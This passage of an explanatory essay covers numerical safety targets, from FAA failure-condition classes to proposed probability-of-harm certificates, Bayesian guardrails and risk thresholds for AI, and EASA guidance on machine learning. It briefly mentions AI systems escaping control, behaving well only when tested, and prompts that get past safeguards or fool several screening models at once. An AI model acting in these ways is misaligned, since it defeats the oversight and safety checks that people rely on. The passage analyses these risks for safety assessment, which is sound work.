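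Commenters on the 2024 rule also questioned the boundaries between classes. Canada's regulator wanted the definitions to mention how hard a pilot must work to keep control, with "considerable" effort for a major condition and "intense" effort for a hazardous one. The FAA replied that its definitions already covered the crew's workload. It also dropped a note that would have defined the "small number" of deaths in a hazardous condition as one, after manufacturers called it too restrictive. Applicants have long set that number according to the size of the aircraft and the fleet, and the FAA will continue to accept this. Applicants may therefore draw the boundary between hazardous and catastrophic conditions in different places, although the permitted probability changes there by a factor of a hundred.

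The rule covers new aircraft types and changes large enough to require an updated certification basis, so it will affect the fleet slowly. Most airliners now flying will keep the rules under which the FAA approved them. Some manufacturers also wanted the FAA to update its separate regulation on stability augmentation and automatic flight-control systems at the same time. The FAA declined, and in 2024 it was still discussing guidance on that regulation with other countries' authorities.

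## Probability-of-harm figures for AI systems, since 2024

In 2024 several groups of researchers proposed numerical safety targets for artificial intelligence. They were concerned with harms such as cyberattacks on power grids, help for terrorists seeking biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Some wanted, in effect, a certificate stating that the probability of a named harm, calculated relative to a model of the world, is below a bound. Others wanted companies to set limits on estimated risk or to carry out a PRA of each system.

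### Bounds that depend on a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI systems as dangerous as aircraft and nuclear plants should have to meet standards at least as strict. They doubt that testing can supply the evidence, because testers may miss a serious flaw. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might even recognise that it is under test and behave differently. They propose three components instead:

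- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which checks the system against the specification within the world model and produces a certificate that others can audit.

The certificate may be a proof that the system always satisfies the specification, an upper bound on the probability that it fails to, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computation. The world model should cover every relevant future effect and be conservative. With such figures, society could set a limit on the yearly frequency of accidents of each size, as Farmer proposed for reactors in 1967.

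The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the model leaves out the possibility that thieves copy the system and run it elsewhere, the proof is still mathematically valid but does not protect against that harm.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked on the verifier. They propose a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each action just before the AI takes it, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. The guardrail uses many theories of how the world works, each with a plausibility that Bayes' theorem updates as data arrive. Averaging the theories' predictions, as the Lewis Committee's formula does with models, could drown out a minority theory that correctly predicts harm. The safest policy would be to use the highest harm probability that any theory gives, but then one far-fetched theory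 could block everything. The guardrail therefore multiplies each theory's plausibility by its harm probability, picks the theory with the largest product, and takes that theory's harm probability as the bound. With invented figures:

| Theory | Plausibility given the data | Probability of harm from the action | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 percent | 10^-6 | 9 × 10^-7 |
| B | 9 percent | 10^-3 | 9 × 10^-5 |
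| C | 1 percent | 10^-1 | 10^-3 |

The average probability of harm is about 1.1 × 10^-3, but the guardrail selects theory C and reports a bound of 10^-1. If it blocks anything above 10^-2, it blocks this action, even though the average is below that threshold.

The bound is sound once the true theory has become the most plausible one. The chosen theory's product of plausibility and harm probability is at least as large as the true theory's, and its plausibility is no greater, so its harm probability can't be lower. Bengio and his co-authors prove that, for independent observations of an unchanging process, the true theory eventually becomes and remains the most plausible, but they do not show how much data that takes. If theory C were true but its plausibility were still only one in a million, the guardrail would pick theory B and report a bound a hundred times too low.

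The true theory must also be on the list. If it is not, more data will lead the guardrail to favor the listed theories that best match the observations, and these may still be badly wrong about a rare harm. Risk assessments have the same problem when they omit an accident sequence.

### Likelihood bands and risk thresholds

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to the nuclear method. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and means of acting on the world, along with the parts of society it could affect, and trace how each might lead to harm. For example, an assessor imagines one capability at its highest plausible level, holds everything else fixed, and looks for harms that become possible. The assessor then places each scenario in a severity band and a likelihood band, each covering roughly a factor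 of ten, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

Broad likelihood bands are reasonable because evidence is scarce, but they make it hard to tell whether a system meets a limit. If ten scenarios each have a likelihood between 10^-5 and 10^-4 per year, the total is between 10^-4 and 10^-3, so an assessor could not tell whether the system meets a limit of 3 × 10^-4 per year.

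Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish limits on the computation used in training, limits on what a model can do (capability thresholds), and limits on the likelihood and severity of harm (risk thresholds). They consider risk thresholds the most principled but the hardest to apply reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They cite the NRC's use of its safety goals as a precedent.

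A limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy Koessler and colleagues suggest is to split an estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, different assessors might consider the idea, the acquisition of material, its multiplication, its formulation and its release.

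Multiplying the assessors' answers gives the probability of an attack only if each answer estimates the chance of a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each of the five steps has a probability of one in ten when considered alone, the product is 10^-5. But a group that has managed the first two steps is probably unusually capable. If its chance at each later step is one in two, the probability of an attack is 1.25 × 10^-3, 125 times higher. Multiplying the standalone probabilities is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of valves that share a cause of failure.

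### What companies and regulators use

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found no AI company that had set a clear limit on the likelihood of harm it would accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published capability thresholds instead. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the companies could define these by capability. In 2025 Wisakanto and colleagues criticised the companies' frameworks for lacking quantifiable thresholds. These findings don't show whether any company has since adopted a yearly figure.

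The capability approach resembles aviation's treatment of software. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe them, Anthropic's safety levels grade AI systems by how dangerous their capabilities are and match precautions to the grade. Like the software levels in DO-178, they have no failure rates attached. The European Union's AI Act tells providers of the most capable models to consider the severity and probability of risks, but its numerical threshold for identifying those models is 10^25 operations of training computation.

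In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning in aircraft. The paper starts from aviation's convention of estimating failure rates for hardware but not for software. That convention is hard to apply to machine learning because engineers expect a trained model to be wrong on some of its inputs.

A model that checks ten camera images a second for the runway and misjudges one in 10,000 makes an error about every 17 minutes, so the rest of the system has to catch its errors. A designer might have the system act only when ten consecutive images agree. Ten errors in a row would have a probability of 10^-40 if the errors were independent, but images a tenth of a second apart look almost the same, so glare that causes one error may cause ten.

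EASA's principle is that a system with machine learning should be no riskier than an equivalent traditional one. Applicants still classify failure conditions, set safety objectives in proportion to their severity, and look for common causes of failure. They also have to define performance measures for the machine-learning part, analyse what happens when it receives inputs outside its intended conditions, and identify the sources of uncertainty, which EASA notes is not new to aviation. After approval, assessment continues using data from service.

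EASA then formally proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. In June 2026 the agency released a third issue of the concept paper for ten weeks of comment. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to systems that act with little or no human intervention.

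EASA (2026) summarised its approach to AI in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It wants more evidence when the safety risk is higher or people rely more on the system, on matters such as the intended use, training data, the human's role and monitoring in service. The summary gives no failure rate for machine learning. The existing targets for aircraft systems still matter, because EASA wants its AI guidance to follow current safety assessments as closely as possible.

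### Events, years and copies

Nuclear and aviation practice suggests that a harm certificate for an AI system would first have to specify which event its figure covers. The FAA once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. An AI developer who certifies 10^-6 a year for each of 50 kinds of harm has allowed a total of 5 × 10^-5 a year.

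The developer also has to decide which harms to attribute to the system. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold might include harm by malicious users but exclude harm to workers whom AI displaces. For cyberattacks, which happen anyway, they would usually count only the increase the system causes. That increase has to be measured against a baseline. If every company's baseline assumes that competitors will release similar systems regardless, each can conclude that its own system adds almost nothing, even if the systems together add a great deal.

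The unit of exposure matters just as much. Koessler and colleagues consider 12 months a convenient period for AI, but note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop and would then fall outside it. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose instead bounds the harm from a single action. An AI service that takes a million actions a day takes about 3.7 × 10^8 a year. If each has a harm probability of 10^-6, the expected number of harms is 365 a year. To keep the yearly total below 10^-6, the average probability per action would have to be below 3 × 10^-15, as far beyond testing as the figures Butler and Finelli calculated for flight software.

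A yearly figure may apply to each running copy or to all of them together. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a probability of 10^-6 of causing harm in a year. The expected number of harmful failures is 10^-3 a year, however the failures are related. If the copies fail independently, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure somewhere, almost always in a single copy. If one flaw makes all of them fail at once, the chance is 1 in a million, but the failure involves all 1,000 copies. Power grids or hospitals could probably cope much better with the failure of one copy than with the failure of all of them. Copies of one model share their flaws, so a certificate should limit how often accidents of each size may occur, because a limit on the expected number of failures doesn't separate simultaneous failures from single ones.

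Shared flaws also weaken safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues multiply the failure rates of redundant parts, provided the parts fail independently, and suggest that several models could screen for malicious inputs. Two screening models that each miss one attack in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if they were independent. If half the attacks that fool one model also fool the other, they would together miss one in 200. An attacker with time to experiment will look for attacks that fool both.

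The certificate should specify whether its number is a median, a mean or a bound. A bound that holds with 95 percent confidence puts no limit on the rate in the other 5 percent of cases. A regulator that compares means with a target, as the NRC does, needs to know how high the rate could be in those cases.

### A one percent chance that the world model is wrong

Suppose that a developer certifies that an AI system has a probability of 10^-6 a year of causing a particular catastrophe. A regulator thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the world model is wrong, and that the probability would then be 10^-2 a year. The regulator's overall figure is

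0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 10^-2 ≈ 10^-4 per year

This is about 100 times the certified figure, and 99 percent of it comes from the possibility that the certificate leaves out.

The argument comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who wrote about the risk of global catastrophes, including fears that particle accelerators might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for its improbability is sound. Then

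P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A scientific report estimates only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if its argument A is sound. In one example, a report puts that probability at one in a billion. A reader who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, should put the overall probability at just over one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about a physicist's remark that the probability of an accelerator disaster was below 10^-40, since the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger.

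The formula also shows which improvements are worth making:

| Certified probability per year | Chance that the world model is wrong | Probability per year if it is wrong | Overall probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 1 percent | 10^-2 | 1.0 × 10^-4 |
| 10^-9 | 1 percent | 10^-2 | 1.0 × 10^-4 |
| 10^-6 | 0.1 percent | 10^-2 | 1.1 × 10^-5 |
| 10^-6 | 1 percent | 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-6 |

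Making the certified figure a thousand times smaller barely reduces the overall risk. Reducing the chance that the model behind the figure is wrong, or the damage the system could do if it is, helps a great deal. A developer could limit that damage by restricting what the system can reach, much as a reactor's containment limits the harm from an unpredicted core melt.

A 1 percent chance of error is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all received close scrutiny, and hospital studies in which 1 to 2 percent of drug doses were wrong. These figures come from other kinds of work, so they are only a rough guide. The paper also separates errors of theory, model and calculation. A formal proof can nearly eliminate errors of calculation, but it cannot show that the world model describes people and institutions correctly.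 If the theory has a 99.9 percent chance of being adequate, the model 99 percent and the calculation 99.9 percent, the chance of a flaw somewhere is 1.2 percent. Eliminating calculation errors entirely would lower that only to 1.1 percent.

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument is more likely to raise an extremely small calculated probability than to lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. Although every argument might be flawed, they do not consider the search for assurance hopeless, because a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the overall figure in the example falls to about 2 × 10^-6. But two teams that use the same data or share an assumption about human behaviour may make the same mistake, as separately written versions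 of a program do.

The calculation's weak point is that both the 1 percent and the 10^-2 are degrees of belief with little evidence behind them. A developer who thinks a wrong model would mean a rate of 10^-5 gets the last row of the table, about a hundredth of the regulator's figure. The developer and the regulator could agree on every line of the proof and still disagree about whether the system meets a target of 10^-5. Bengio and colleagues' method reduces this problem by including rival theories in the calculation, but the true theory may not be among them.

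### When a system misses its limit

Koessler and colleagues write that a company whose risk estimate exceeds its limit might have to reduce the risk before going ahead, commission further tests from outsiders, or notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to refuse permission. They also describe the two-level scheme that British nuclear inspectors use. They want the limits to inform such decisions but not determine them while risk estimates remain unreliable. The NRC treated its safety goals with similar caution.

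A certificate also needs a rule for what happens if the harm occurs. In the regulator's example, a single catastrophe in the first year would raise the probability that the world model is wrong from 1 percent to about 99 percent, because the event is far more likely if the model is wrong than if the true rate is 10^-6. One accident is much weaker evidence against a target of 10^-4 for a fleet of reactors, where a few accidents over decades are unsurprising. Suspending the certificate after the first event would therefore be reasonable. Otherwise a developer could explain away each event, as Downer found nuclear experts had done after Fukushima.

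Ten years without harm would lower the regulator's probability that the model is wrong only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, and a century without harm would lower it to about 0.4 percent. Near misses and small accidents happen often enough to provide evidence sooner, and Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on them.

### How far the comparison with reactors holds

Rasmussen's team estimated the frequency of core melts before any commercial reactor had melted, so the lack of an accident record does not by itself rule out such estimates for AI. Wisakanto and colleagues make this case, noting that other industries have used probabilistic risk assessment successfully with limited historical data. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the objection that AI has no objective probabilities by citing the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had no large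 trials to draw on either, so their case differs from AI's only in degree. The paper argues that people who must choose have to work with imprecise expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Rasmussen's team had failure records for valves, pumps and relays. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that modern AI does not divide into components in this way. An engineer can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers, but nobody can do the same with the internal parts of a neural network. AI assessors are more like the analysts who estimated operator errors for the NRC's study of five plants and disagreed widely.

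AI systems also change faster than reactors. A developer may retrain or replace a model within months, and an estimate for one version may not apply to the next. Aviation regulators can partly avoid this problem by restricting what they approve. EASA expects evidence that an AI system works reliably within declared operating conditions, including evidence of configuration control, which means keeping track of changes to the system. But a system's surroundings can also change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If human drivers grow used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, the record no longer shows how safe the car is.

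Adversaries are a more serious problem for failure rates. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a system's safeguards. If users send a million ordinary prompts a day, one will get through about every three years. But an attacker who finds such a prompt can use it immediately, repeat it and publish it, so the one-in-a-billion rate no longer predicts how often the safeguards will fail. The Reactor Safety Study left out sabotage, but an estimate for AI that left out deliberate attacks would miss many of the harms people most want to prevent. The system may also act like an adversary, by meeting its objectives in ways its designers did not foresee or, unlike a valve, by behaving well only when it is being tested.

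This objection is strongest against estimates that treat failures as random. The kind of proof Dalrymple and colleagues want would cover every input, including hostile ones, so an attacker could succeed only by doing something the world model leaves out. A PRA can also be useful without a reliable total, as the one for the Zion plant was. An assessor who found that most paths to harm from an AI system depended on one filter failing would have good reason to add a different kind of safeguard, whatever the true probability of harm.
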